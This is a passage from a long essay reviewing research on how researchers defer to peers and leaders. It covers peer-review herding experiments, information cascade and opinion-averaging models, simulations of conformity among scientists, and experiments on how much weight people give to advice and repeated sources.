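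Beyer (1978) surveyed journal editors in four fields and found some evidence that those in the less developed fields were "somewhat more likely" to consider things such as whether they knew the author. Yoels (1974) studied seven fields and found that the chief editors of social science journals were more inclined to choose board members from their own institutions.

Pfeffer attributes these results to people deciding on other grounds when their field has no shared standard of good work. This is plausible, but the studies did not observe people deferring to each other. A board member might favour her own department's papers because she trusts her colleagues' judgement, which would be deference, but she might also do so because she shares their taste in methods or wants to help her friends. Institutions might also get seats on boards because their people already publish a lot in ways that the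 controls for size and quality miss.

Rejection rates also differ widely between fields. Pfeffer cites Hargens (1988), who found that journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60% or more of submissions, while those in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science accepted 20% or less. Connections can make more difference at a journal that rejects 80% of submissions, even if its editors are no more inclined to rely on them than editors elsewhere.

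Stephen Cole disputed the ranking of the sciences in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983). He separated each science's core, the fairly small body of knowledge that everyone in the field accepts, from its research frontier, where people are producing new work. Physicists agree about their core far more than sociologists do. Cole found no such difference at the frontier, where reviewers of grant proposals, for example, disagreed with each other about as much in the natural sciences as in the social sciences.

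If Cole was right, reviewers of physics and sociology proposals are in much the same position, because neither can yet see how a project will turn out, although physicists will often find out sooner. Something other than uncertainty about the proposals would then have to explain the extra influence of board membership in the social sciences. Both Cole's evidence and the evidence on the rank order are fairly old.

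*How advanced is the strategy paradigm?* (2005) gives another reason to doubt that low consensus leads to favouritism. It followed the research careers of 945 academics in business strategy, a field scholars had described as at an early stage. Their research output was low by the standards of other fields, but merit explained it far better than non-merit factors did. Although academics usually measure merit by things like publications, which partly record what peers approved of, the result still suggests that a young field does not have to depend on connections.

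A bigger problem is that all comparisons between fields rank them by consensus, which is a poor proxy for feedback. Pfeffer makes this point himself, although for another purpose. Economists agree with each other much more than sociologists do, even though both study people and he sees little evidence that economic behaviour is easier to predict. He thinks that fields partly create and impose consensus, and he quotes Cole's remark that they do so by "vesting authority in elites", with the stars of the discipline as gatekeepers. A field can therefore score high on consensus because its members defer. Anyone who took that consensus as a sign of good feedback would wrongly conclude that good feedback goes with little deference in that field.

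It would be better to watch one field whose feedback changes while its people and habits mostly stay the same. Mathematics may be such a field now that computers can check some long proofs. If mathematicians start to care less about who has vouched for a proof, that would be better evidence for the premise than another comparison of physics with sociology. The test would still be imperfect, because AI systems are also changing much else in mathematics.

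### Reviewers who see each other's opinions

Experimenters can study how researchers treat each other's opinions more directly in peer review, because they can randomize what a reviewer sees or who speaks first. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion pulls the decision towards their own view. The trial took place at ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, where each paper gets three or four independent reviews. The reviewers then read each other's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online before senior colleagues decide whether to accept it.

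They picked 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. None of the reviewers knew about the experiment. Many ignored the request, as they were free to do, but enough complied to make the two groups differ. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. On the conference's six-point scale, the openers had initially given the papers an average of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

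The conference accepted 21% of the papers where an enthusiastic reviewer was asked to open the discussion, compared with 25% of those where a critic was asked to. If reviewers herded behind the first speaker, the papers with an enthusiastic opener should have done better. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.122). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points worse to 1 point better for papers with an enthusiastic opener, so such an opener can hardly have helped much. The request changed who spoke first in fewer than half of the discussions, so the true effect of speaking first could be about twice as large, which would still be small.

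Reviewers did influence each other in another way, in that their scores converged whoever spoke first. During the discussion, the spread of scores for the same paper fell by about a fifth in both groups. Reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores a little if they had been enthusiastic and raised them if they had been critical. The other reviewers moved the opposite way, so the average score barely changed.

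Two other sets of experiments found stronger effects. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) had faculty at American medical schools score research proposals, then showed them made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. Reviewers changed their own score 47% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues cite this as careful evidence that social influence on experts is strong. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues reported two experiments of this type in 2021, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by a larger amount than they raised them after seeing higher ones, which would tend to count against unusual projects.

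These results seem to conflict with the ICML trial, but the experimenters changed different things. Teplitskiy and Lane changed what reviewers believed their colleagues thought. The ICML trial changed only the order in which reviewers spoke, and every reviewer could read the same set of opinions whichever group the paper was in. A reviewer can easily be swayed by what colleagues think without caring who says it first. ICML reviewers could also read written arguments and the authors' reply, so they could judge a criticism on its merits. A reviewer who sees only a stranger's score can do little except move towards it or ignore it. The ICML trial's main outcome was also a group decision, in which one reviewer's move up can cancel another's move down, whereas the other experiments counted each individual's revisions.

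None of these experiments tests the premise by itself, because no reviewer in them had direct feedback. A researcher could test it by showing reviewers the same invented scores for proposals whose results will arrive within a month and for proposals whose results will take ten years. If the premise is right, reviewers should change their own scores more on the ten-year proposals.

Reviewers who move towards each other may not be getting closer to the truth. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. After talking, the two members of a pair agreed with each other more, but they agreed no better with reviewers in other pairs. If talking had helped them judge the care more accurately, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

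## How copying others can displace independent judgement

Economists and philosophers use mathematical models to study how people in a group can come to agree without getting closer to the truth. The modelers decide what is true and what information each person sees. A model can show what follows from its assumptions but not how often they hold in a real field, so the percentages below are illustrations, not estimates for any actual community.

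### A queue of people who see only choices

Suppose engineers choose one after another between two seal designs, one of which is better. Each has run a private test with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the better design. Each sees what everyone before her chose, but not their test results. They all reason correctly and want only to pick the better design. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an engineer follows her own test.

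The first engineer chooses the design her test favours, so the second can infer what that test showed. If the second engineer's own test disagrees, the two results cancel out and she follows her own. The first two choices therefore reveal two test results. Suppose both engineers chose design A. Even if the third engineer's test favours B, the results she knows of favour A by two to one, so she chooses A whatever her test showed. The fourth engineer realises this, so she learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after her.

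In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those before them regardless of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) introduced the idea independently.

Copying starts as soon as one design leads by two. To find out how often the group goes wrong, take the engineers in pairs. Both tests are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise the pair disagrees, the score is level, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group settles on the worse design is therefore

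(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5, or 20%.

If 101 engineers each followed their own test and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The queue does about as well as a vote among five people, however long it is, because copying starts on average after fewer than four choices. The later engineers may have run their tests well, but nobody else learns their results.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when the tests are better or worse:

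| How often each test is right | Queue settles on the worse design | Majority of 101 independent engineers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 16% |
| 67% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 75% | 10% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 90% | 1% | Practically never |

Weak evidence makes both groups less accurate, but adding voters can make up for it. At 55% accuracy, a vote among 1,001 engineers would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, while a queue of 1,001 would still be wrong 40% of the time.

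The error is only as low as 20% if people trust their own test whenever the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin instead, which makes early choices less informative and raises the error to 29%. A weak hint that everyone shares does nearly as much damage, raising the average error from 20% to about 28% when private signals are right two times in three. In an example of Banerjee's, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the shared belief decides the choice, and all 100 end up at A.

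A slightly better-informed leader can also make the group less accurate. Suppose the first engineer's test is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is still right two times in three. The second engineer has good reason to trust the first one's choice over her own test, and so does everyone after her. The group is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, which is 30% of the time. Nobody has overreacted, since each engineer gives the leader's choice the weight it deserves. The loss arises because an engineer who copies makes the best choice she can for herself, but everyone behind her learns nothing about her own test result. Banerjee calls this the *herd externality*.

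### When a cascade should and should not form

Copying displaces independent judgement here mainly because people are assumed to see each other's choices but not their reasons. If the engineers could read each other's test reports, an engineer who followed the crowd would still add her result to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of results favouring B would eventually persuade everyone to switch.

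Choices can also reveal people's reasons if the options are fine-grained enough. Banerjee describes a variant in which each person states a best guess on a continuous scale. Others can tell from the exact number how that person's own evidence affected the guess, so no information is lost and the guesses converge on the truth. Cascades form when many different sets of evidence lead to the same choice, such as "adopt design A".

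In the lecture slides *Behavioral Social Learning*, Pei (2021) lists two conditions under which rational people who learn from each other end up choosing well: a rich enough set of possible choices, and *unbounded* private signals, meaning that somebody will occasionally get evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. These are serious objections to applying the herding model widely, but Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herding can still occur with fine-grained choices if the model doesn't assume that people act in a fixed order.

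Research meets these conditions unevenly. Papers contain reasons, so a cascade should be less likely among specialists who read each other's arguments closely. But researchers often see only each other's decisions, such as whom a department hired, which proposal got the grant, or which topic a respected colleague moved into. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the example of a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper. The referee sees the verdicts but not the reports, and should lean towards rejection even if the paper looks good. Researchers are also much less likely to have overwhelming private evidence in a field where outcomes take a long time to appear.

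Banerjee notes that academia gives most of the credit to whoever finds the right answer first, which makes it more attractive to back an idea that nobody else is backing. In his model, this competition delays herding, but once enough people have chosen the same option, even informed people give up the chance of the larger reward for being first and join them.

In the cascade model, a cascade breaks easily because it rests on the evidence of only a few early people. If a public test as reliable as one engineer's private test comes out against A, the lead shrinks from two to one, and the next engineer will use her own result again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when each signal is right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person in line is in the correct cascade 81% of the time with no public results, 86% with an average of one public result per thousand people, and 98% with an average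 of ten. A field may therefore need very little direct feedback to escape a bad cascade, provided that everyone sees the feedback and it bears on the question people are copying each other about.

One of their illustrations is a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. None grew it in 1945, and 60% did by 1947. By 1949, after the villagers had decided that it tasted worse, only 3% still grew it. Tasting the corn gave them direct feedback within a harvest. The case fits the theory, but it would look much the same if the growers had each tried the corn on their own and disliked it.

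### Repeated averaging

In conversation, people usually say more than "A" or "B", and they talk more than once. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this. Each person starts with an estimate, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when this process leads a large group to the truth.

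Take three engineers who estimate the chance that a seal will fail. Ana says 10%, Ben 40% and Cleo 70%. Ana gives equal weight to Ben and Cleo, Ben listens only to Ana, and Cleo listens only to Ben. After one round their estimates are 55%, 10% and 40%. They swing back and forth for a while and then settle on 34%, because

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 34.

The numbers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are their influence weights, which depend only on who listens to whom. Each person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, with each listener's multiplied by the share of attention he or she gives her, so it helps to have influential listeners. Ben gets half of Ana's 0.4 and all of Cleo's 0.2, which makes 0.4. Google's ranking of web pages uses a related calculation.

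If the starting estimates are independent and right on average, a growing group ends up at the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. That doesn't always happen. For example, engineers in a ring might each talk to their two neighbours and to one central figure, who talks to everybody. If they all divide their attention equally, each person's influence is proportional to the number of people she talks to. The central figure's share is then 25% whether there are a hundred engineers or a million, so a quarter of that person's error stays in the final opinion.

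A useful way to express the damage is the *effective number* of independent opinions. If all starting estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the final opinion is as accurate as a plain average of

1 / Σs²

people, where *s* is each person's influence weight and Σ means adding up over the group. A hundred researchers with equal weights count as a hundred. If one of them has a weight of 0.3 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.7 equally, the sum of squares is 0.09 + 0.49/99 ≈ 0.095, and the effective number is about 10.5. Adding more followers hardly helps. With one person at 0.3, the number can never exceed 1/0.09, which is about 11.

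This assumes that the leader's starting estimate is no better than anyone else's. If the leader knows more, giving their estimate some extra weight improves the result. In this example the leader has about 42 times the weight of an ordinary colleague, which would be right if the leader's estimate rested on as much evidence as 42 colleagues' estimates combined. That might be true of someone with a unique data set, but it is harder to believe of someone whose advantage is twenty more years of thinking about a question that has not yet produced any results.

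Shared training, like influence, can lower the effective number of independent opinions. If a hundred researchers had equal weights, but their training gave their errors a correlation of just 0.1, their opinions would be worth about nine independent ones. This problem would remain even if nobody deferred to the field's leaders.

Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to how accurate that consensus is. An observer therefore can't judge how well a field weighed its evidence from how long it took to agree.

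In DeGroot's model each person gets only one piece of evidence, at the start, which is roughly the position of the waste engineers. In practice many people in such a field may have no evidence of their own. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to that case. People without evidence adopt the opinions that reach them first, so an informed person's weight grows with the number of uninformed people nearby, and the final opinion may reflect only a fraction of the available evidence. Suppose that five of a hundred researchers have evidence, that one of them is the nearest source for 60 people including herself, and that the other four are the nearest source for ten each. If everyone has the same number of contacts, her evidence gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the others' gets 0.1, so the five pieces together are worth only 1/(0.6² + 4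 × 0.1²) = 2.5 equally weighted pieces.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People in DeGroot's model mistakenly keep averaging opinions as though each round brought new information, when much of what they hear repeats their own and their friends' earlier opinions. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition *persuasion bias*. As a result, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is.

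The engineer in the earlier example should go from 20% to 33% on a rival design after the field's leading figure adopts it, because the news doubles her odds. If two more colleagues then tell her they favour the design, but are only repeating the leading figure, she should stay at 33%. If she treats all three opinions as separate evidence, she will double her odds three times and reach 67%. This is overreaction in the strict sense, and she might never notice it, because she sees three experts agreeing.

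The error compounds when everyone makes it. Suppose people speak in turn, and each says exactly how convinced she is. Each adds her own evidence to everything she has heard, as if every earlier speaker had reported only private evidence. The second speaker's statement already includes the first speaker's evidence, so the third speaker counts that evidence twice, and the fourth counts it four times. The tenth counts it 256 times, and it makes up half of her total. Her total is only as reliable as three equally weighted pieces of evidence, though it draws on ten. Eyster and Rabin's *Rational and Naive Herding* shows that such naive followers can herd on the wrong answer even where people have rich information and rational people never would. They also become fully confident, so observing others can leave them worse off on average.

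The correct way to handle shared sources is surprisingly demanding. Say Ben and Cleo have each heard Ana's view and combined it with a test of their own, and Dev now hears all three. Ben's opinion contains Ana's evidence plus his own, and so does Cleo's. If Dev adds up Ben and Cleo, he has counted Ana twice, so he has to subtract her once:

Ben + Cleo − Ana.

Given what Ben and Cleo say, Dev should lean *away* from Ana's view. *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* uses the word "anti-imitate" for this, and proves that in most natural arrangements other than a single-file queue, fully rational people must anti-imitate some of those they observe. Few researchers would think of moving away from a respected colleague's view because two other people agree with her. Dev could avoid this calculation if Ben and Cleo told him their independent impressions, based only on what their own tests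 had shown.

Weak feedback makes double counting worse because people have less new evidence to report, so repeated evidence makes up a larger share of what they hear. Results that would expose their overconfidence also arrive late. Both effects can occur even when nobody is impressed by status.

### When researchers also get results

In the models so far, people receive evidence once. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal studied groups whose members keep trying different options and watching how their neighbours' attempts turn out. In one of their examples, everyone watches the same few people, whom Golub and Jackson describe as a "royal family". If those few have a run of bad luck with the better option, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody produces the results that would show the mistake. In their model, the group will learn which option is best if each option has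 a supporter confident enough to keep trying it and news of the results can reach everyone.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied this framework to scientists, and Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) describe his model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*. Simulated scientists choose between a treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds slightly more often, without knowing which is which. In each round, they use whichever treatment looks better to them, share their full results with the colleagues they are linked to, and revise their beliefs by drawing correct statistical conclusions from the results they see.

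Zollman found that a scientific community can do better with fewer links between its members. If everyone sees every result, an early string of misleading results can turn the whole community against the better treatment at once. In a sparser network, some scientists don't learn of those results in time, so they keep using the treatment and produce the data that show it is better.

In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the numbers in the model and found that fewer links help only when learning is hard, meaning that the treatments are nearly equal, samples are small and there are few scientists. The original finding has often been cited as a reason to keep research groups apart, but it applies only in those conditions. Small samples are more likely to mislead. If the better treatment works 55% of the time and a scientist tries it on five patients, there is a 41% chance that it works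 for two or fewer and so looks worse than the alternative. With a hundred patients, the chance that fewer than half recover is about 13%, and with a thousand it is close to zero. When misleading results are rare, a community loses nothing by sharing its results widely, and it learns faster.

Zollman's effect can appear in a long-horizon field with small, noisy tests. That gives some reason to worry about a field in which everyone follows the same few people's results. It gives little guidance on how sparse the links between researchers should be, because nobody knows the relevant numbers for any real field, and in the model fewer links also slow the spread of good findings.

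### Wanting to agree

The scientists in these models care only about being right. Weatherall and O'Connor added normative influence, so that a scientist also gains a fixed amount for each linked colleague who chose the same treatment in the last round and loses the same amount for each who chose differently.

The model simulated random networks of ten scientists, with a better treatment that worked 55% of the time and five trials per round. When conformity was worth almost nothing, all ten settled on the better treatment in 96% of simulations. When agreeing with one colleague was worth 0.1, twice the real advantage of the better treatment, that share fell to 55%, only slightly better than chance. With five treatments and strong conformity, the scientists found the best one 19% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with more than 88% when they didn't care about conforming.

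Conformity also crowded out independent judgement by leading some scientists to act against their private beliefs. At a still higher level of conformity, all ten scientists used the same treatment in 99% of simulations, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with the case of Charles Maitland, a British physician who had overseen a successful variolation (an early form of smallpox inoculation) in Turkey in the early 1700s but was reluctant to perform one in front of his colleagues at home. A scientist who privately favours a treatment but doesn't use it produces no data about it, so the others lose her evidence as well as her opinion.

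The shape of the network also mattered. At the conformity level of 0.1, scientists in a ring chose the better treatment in 87% of simulations. Adding a central figure linked to everyone reduced this to 57%. The central scientist has the most influence but also faces the most pressure to conform, because she has the most colleagues to please. Real leaders may face less pressure. Princess Caroline helped to spread variolation in England by having her own daughters treated, and her position probably protected her from the disapproval that worried Maitland.

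Conformity did less harm when one treatment was much better than the other. This fits the worry about weak feedback, since a researcher who can see a large difference will put up with some disapproval to act on it. But conformity often makes people more accurate in an earlier model of Zollman's, where each person gets one private signal, can share only opinions, and then adopts the view that most of their neighbours hold. Following the majority pools independent signals that they have no other way to combine. Weatherall and O'Connor think that this benefit is real but limited to situations in which people can't share evidence directly. A field that gets almost no results is closer to that situation than a hospital is, so some conformity in such a field may be useful.

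*Social Effects in Science* (Martins, 2009) examines how much researchers must trust their own results before a true theory can spread. Martins put 1,024 simulated scientists on a grid, where each could see which of two theories her four neighbours favoured. Some were experimenters. At each step, an experimenter looked at an experiment with probability *ρ* and otherwise at a neighbour's opinion, and either one moved her view by the same amount. Newcomers with mild opinions gradually replaced retiring old scientists.

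Suppose the true theory is new and only one of an experimenter's four neighbours supports it. She gives a share *ρ* of her attention to experiments and the rest to her neighbours. Experiments push her towards the theory with strength *ρ*, while her neighbours, three against and one in favour, push her away with strength (1 − *ρ*)/2. The two forces balance when *ρ* is 1/3. The simulations matched this, since a true theory that started with 1% support never took over when *ρ* was below 1/3 and began to spread when *ρ* was higher. An experimenter whose neighbours all oppose the theory needs *ρ* above 1/2 to move towards it. In versions without retirement and with few experimenters, clusters of scientists who did no experiments kept the wrong view indefinitely by reinforcing each other.

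Martins assumed that experiments are never wrong, which needs to change if the model is to represent a long-horizon field. If an experiment favours the true theory only 60% of the time, its average push towards that theory is one fifth as strong as a perfect experiment's. By the same arithmetic, the experimenter with one ally needs to give experiments about 71% of her attention instead of 33%. So for the truth to spread, researchers with poor feedback would have to rely on it more than other researchers do, whereas the premise is that they rely on it less. The exact figures don't mean much, because the simulated scientists give a weak experiment the same weight as a perfect one.

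### Copying whatever looks successful

Researchers might avoid these problems by ignoring reputation and popularity and copying only work that performs well. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested this policy in 2,301 simulations. Each simulated scientist collected data from an artificial world and built a theory of it. The theory was a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The scientists shared data and copied parts of each other's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy from whoever seemed to be doing best.

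The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the whole artificial world. Even when no scientist copied another, theories looked better on the collected data than they were, and this gap grew with the number of variables in the world. In the most complex worlds, theories fitted the collected data about as well as in the simplest ones but fitted the whole world much worse.

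A strong preference for apparent success widened the gap. It hardly changed the real quality of the average theory. It improved the worst quarter of theories, because struggling scientists dropped bad ideas, but made the best quarter considerably worse (the correlation between the strength of the preference and the real performance of the top theories was −0.57). Scientists who worked on the same part of the world also made much more similar predictions, because they had stopped exploring alternatives that might have led to a better theory. Here, copying limits the evidence and ideas that people gather, whereas in the cascade people gather evidence but fail to use it.

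Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to adjust the scientists' social habits so that their theories would look as successful as possible. The resulting settings combined strong copying of apparent success with the most flexible theories available, which could fit random noise in the data. Compared with communities given randomly chosen settings, these communities ended at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success.

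Of these models, this one most resembles a field with plenty of feedback on the wrong thing, which was the situation of the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it. It also leaves out prestige, so leaders can lead a field astray without anyone deferring to them as people. However, the artificial worlds differ greatly from any real science, and every scientist in a given simulation copied in the same way, whereas in a real field some members copy and some refuse to.

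Louis and Dubova distinguish problems where progress depends on the best solution from those where it depends on avoiding the worst. The result should worry a field more if it faces the first kind. A government that has to seal fifty waste stores without a leak in any of them might gladly give up a brilliant design to get rid of the bad ones, but that would be a bad exchange for a field still looking for its first design that works at all.

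## Whether people give others' views too much weight or too little

In models of copying, people often follow each other too readily. In most experiments on advice, real people make the opposite mistake and stick to their own opinion when they would do better to listen. This is the strongest empirical objection to the third and fourth premises, because if people generally undervalue what others know, it is hard to see how peer cues could crowd out their own judgement or make a whole group overreact to its leaders.

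### Advice from one person

If a woman guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, hears that someone else guessed 300, and settles on 237, her weight of advice is 0.37, which is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters described the adviser in neutral terms, 32% when the description suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

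If two people judge equally well and their errors are independent, each should move halfway to the other's estimate, which halves the expected squared error. Moving 37% of the way reduces it by 47%, so the woman with the coins loses very little accuracy. Underweighting advice does more harm when the adviser is much better. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of hers, she should move 80% of the way, which reduces her expected squared error by 80%. Moving 48% of the way reduces it by only 67%.

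The average weight given to advice also hides differences between people. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, but people often ignored the advice and seldom adopted it fully. If a quarter of people ignore the advice and the rest move halfway towards it, the average weight is about 0.37, though nobody gave it that weight.

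Bailey and colleagues also tested whether people take more advice on uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts, than on questions with a definite answer. Only the adviser's apparent quality predicted the weight of advice independently of the other characteristics, which is further reason to doubt that uncertainty alone makes people rely on their peers.

### Evidence that somebody else found

People can have good reason to discount advice because they usually cannot see how the adviser reached it. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed this reason by letting people learn the adviser's evidence. In their first experiment, 500 people in Chennai guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In one round, each person drew two sets of balls. In another, each drew one set and could learn about a second set by talking to a partner who had drawn it. The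 partners shared the payment for accuracy, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

People responded 54% less to the balls their partner drew than to a second set they drew themselves. They did no better when the experimenter told them exactly what their partner had drawn. In a second experiment, some people sat next to their partner and watched the draws. A third experiment took place online, with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States.

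| How people learned about the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the partner | 54% |
| The experimenter told them | 87% |
| The experimenter told them, then they talked to the partner | 46% |
| They watched the partner draw | 41% |
| They saw the draws on a screen (online experiment) | 17% |

The mistake cost people much of what they could have earned from their partner's draws. In the first experiment, each extra ball that people drew themselves raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while each extra ball that their partner drew raised them by 0.57 rupees after a conversation. Most people also seemed unaware of the bias. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but these people still responded 15% less to their partner's draws.

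Nobody in the first experiment learned the right answer between rounds, so the bias does not depend on feedback. Conlon and colleagues suggest that it might affect decisions whose results lie far in the future, such as the choice of a career. That would include most decisions in a long-horizon field. They also found that the bias nearly vanished online, falling to 4%, when people's "own" draws appeared on the screen without a click. If having to click a button can make people favour their own evidence, a researcher who has spent three years collecting hers may favour it much more.

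### Following a queue

Economists have tested the cascade model by giving people a private clue about which of two options is correct, showing them what earlier participants chose, and paying them for choosing correctly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. Hanson's *The Wisdom Of Others* quotes the total as 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. That was enough data to estimate when people would have earned more by following the others, given how earlier participants actually behaved. In those situations, most people failed to follow them. The average person went against her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough.

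Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed nearly the same data and found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the clues' reliability from the data, whereas they used the true figures, which the experimenters had told participants. In their analysis, the average person switched to following others when the odds against their own clue were roughly 3:2. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what they could have. When their own clue was the better guide, they earned 93%. People in these experiments do give their own evidence too much weight, but this reduces their earnings moderately.

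### When people copy too much

Cascade experiments usually give everyone clues of similar quality, so they offer few chances to see people follow a crowd they should ignore. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) created such chances in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*. Seven people guessed in turn and in public, each with a clue that was right two times in three. Other people watched and then guessed in private, some of them with a much better clue that was right six times in seven.

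The public guesses never held more information than about two people's clues, because later guessers were mostly copying. Two such clues give odds of 4:1 for the crowd's answer, while the watcher's own clue gives odds of 6:1 against it, so she should follow her own clue however many people disagree. But when the guesses against her clue outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average watcher joined the majority. Watchers with the best clues would have earned more without seeing the others' guesses.

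People whose clues were right only 57% of the time made the opposite mistake. When a single guess contradicted their clue, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the clue, although they had much more to gain by following the guess. Both mistakes were common. *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), which reports an earlier experiment of this kind, found that people lost much more by naively following others than by relying too heavily on their own information.

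The watchers seem to have reacted to the number of people who disagreed with them and paid too little attention to how much evidence those people had. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this kind of mistake without a crowd. Their subjects estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with one of the other three. Everyone knew how the reports were produced, and both groups had the same information.

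In one round, the estimates from computers A, B, C and D were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate, 12, and its average with each of the others, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could have recovered B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and done the same for C and D. Many instead averaged the four numbers they saw and got about 9.9, which gave A's estimate an influence weight of 62.5% when it should have had 25%. The true number was 10, so the mistake helped in that round. Over the whole experiment, though, subjects who saw the mixed reports earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 for the others.

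Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median answer in the second group lay 68% of the way from the correct answer to the naive average. Few people were near that point, because most either solved the problem or gave an answer close to the naive average. Higher pay hardly changed the median. But people could do the arithmetic once they noticed that it was necessary. In a simpler version with only two numbers, the median subject made no error, and when people worked on both versions of the four-computer problem, the great majority gave the right answer.

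People make a similar mistake when the reports come from other people. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) gave each of 168 students a private number and asked them to add it to the private numbers of everyone who had answered earlier. Students could see the earlier answers but not the other students' private numbers. When students answered one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last answer, and 75% did. They earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

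In the other version, four students answered at the same time. Each of the four second-round answers included all four numbers from the first round, so a third-round student who added up the second-round answers had to subtract the first-round numbers three times. Students in that round subtracted earlier answers only about a third of the time. Later students built on these errors, and the answers became far too extreme. On average, the students would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone who answered before them.

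A research field is more like this second version, because many people write at the same time after reading the same earlier work. But adding numbers is an artificial task. Eyster and colleagues note that people might handle opinions better than sums, or might handle them worse because repetition is seldom so easy to see in real conversations.

### How both mistakes can happen at once

A person can give each colleague too little weight and still give one source too much, if enough colleagues repeat what that source says. Suppose an engineer should double her odds on a rival design when the field's leading figure adopts it, which would raise her probability from 20% to 33%. If she discounts other people's evidence by half, she multiplies her odds by the square root of two, about 1.4, and her probability rises to only 26%.

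Five more colleagues then tell her that they favour the design, each only because the leading figure does. She discounts each of their views by half as well, but treats them as separate sources. The six opinions have each multiplied her odds by about 1.4, for a total factor of eight, and she now gives the design a 67% chance. She has overreacted to the leading figure's view even though she gave each person's view too little weight.

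If someone gives each opinion a fraction *d* of the weight it deserves and *n* people repeat the same source, that source gets *n* × *d* times its proper weight, which is too much once *n* exceeds 1/*d*. For the people who talked to a partner in Chennai, *d* was about 0.46, so three people repeating a source would have been enough. For the online sample, *d* was 0.83, so two would have been enough. These thresholds are only arithmetic, since Conlon and colleagues did not test repeated sources, and people may discount later repetitions more heavily than the first. March and Ziegelmeyer's results suggest that people don't discount them enough.

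The evidence on advice therefore counts less against the fourth premise than it seems to. A low weight of advice would protect a field whose members hear the leading figure's opinion once, but not one whose members also hear it from two former students, a funder and a popular blog.

### What influence does to a group's accuracy

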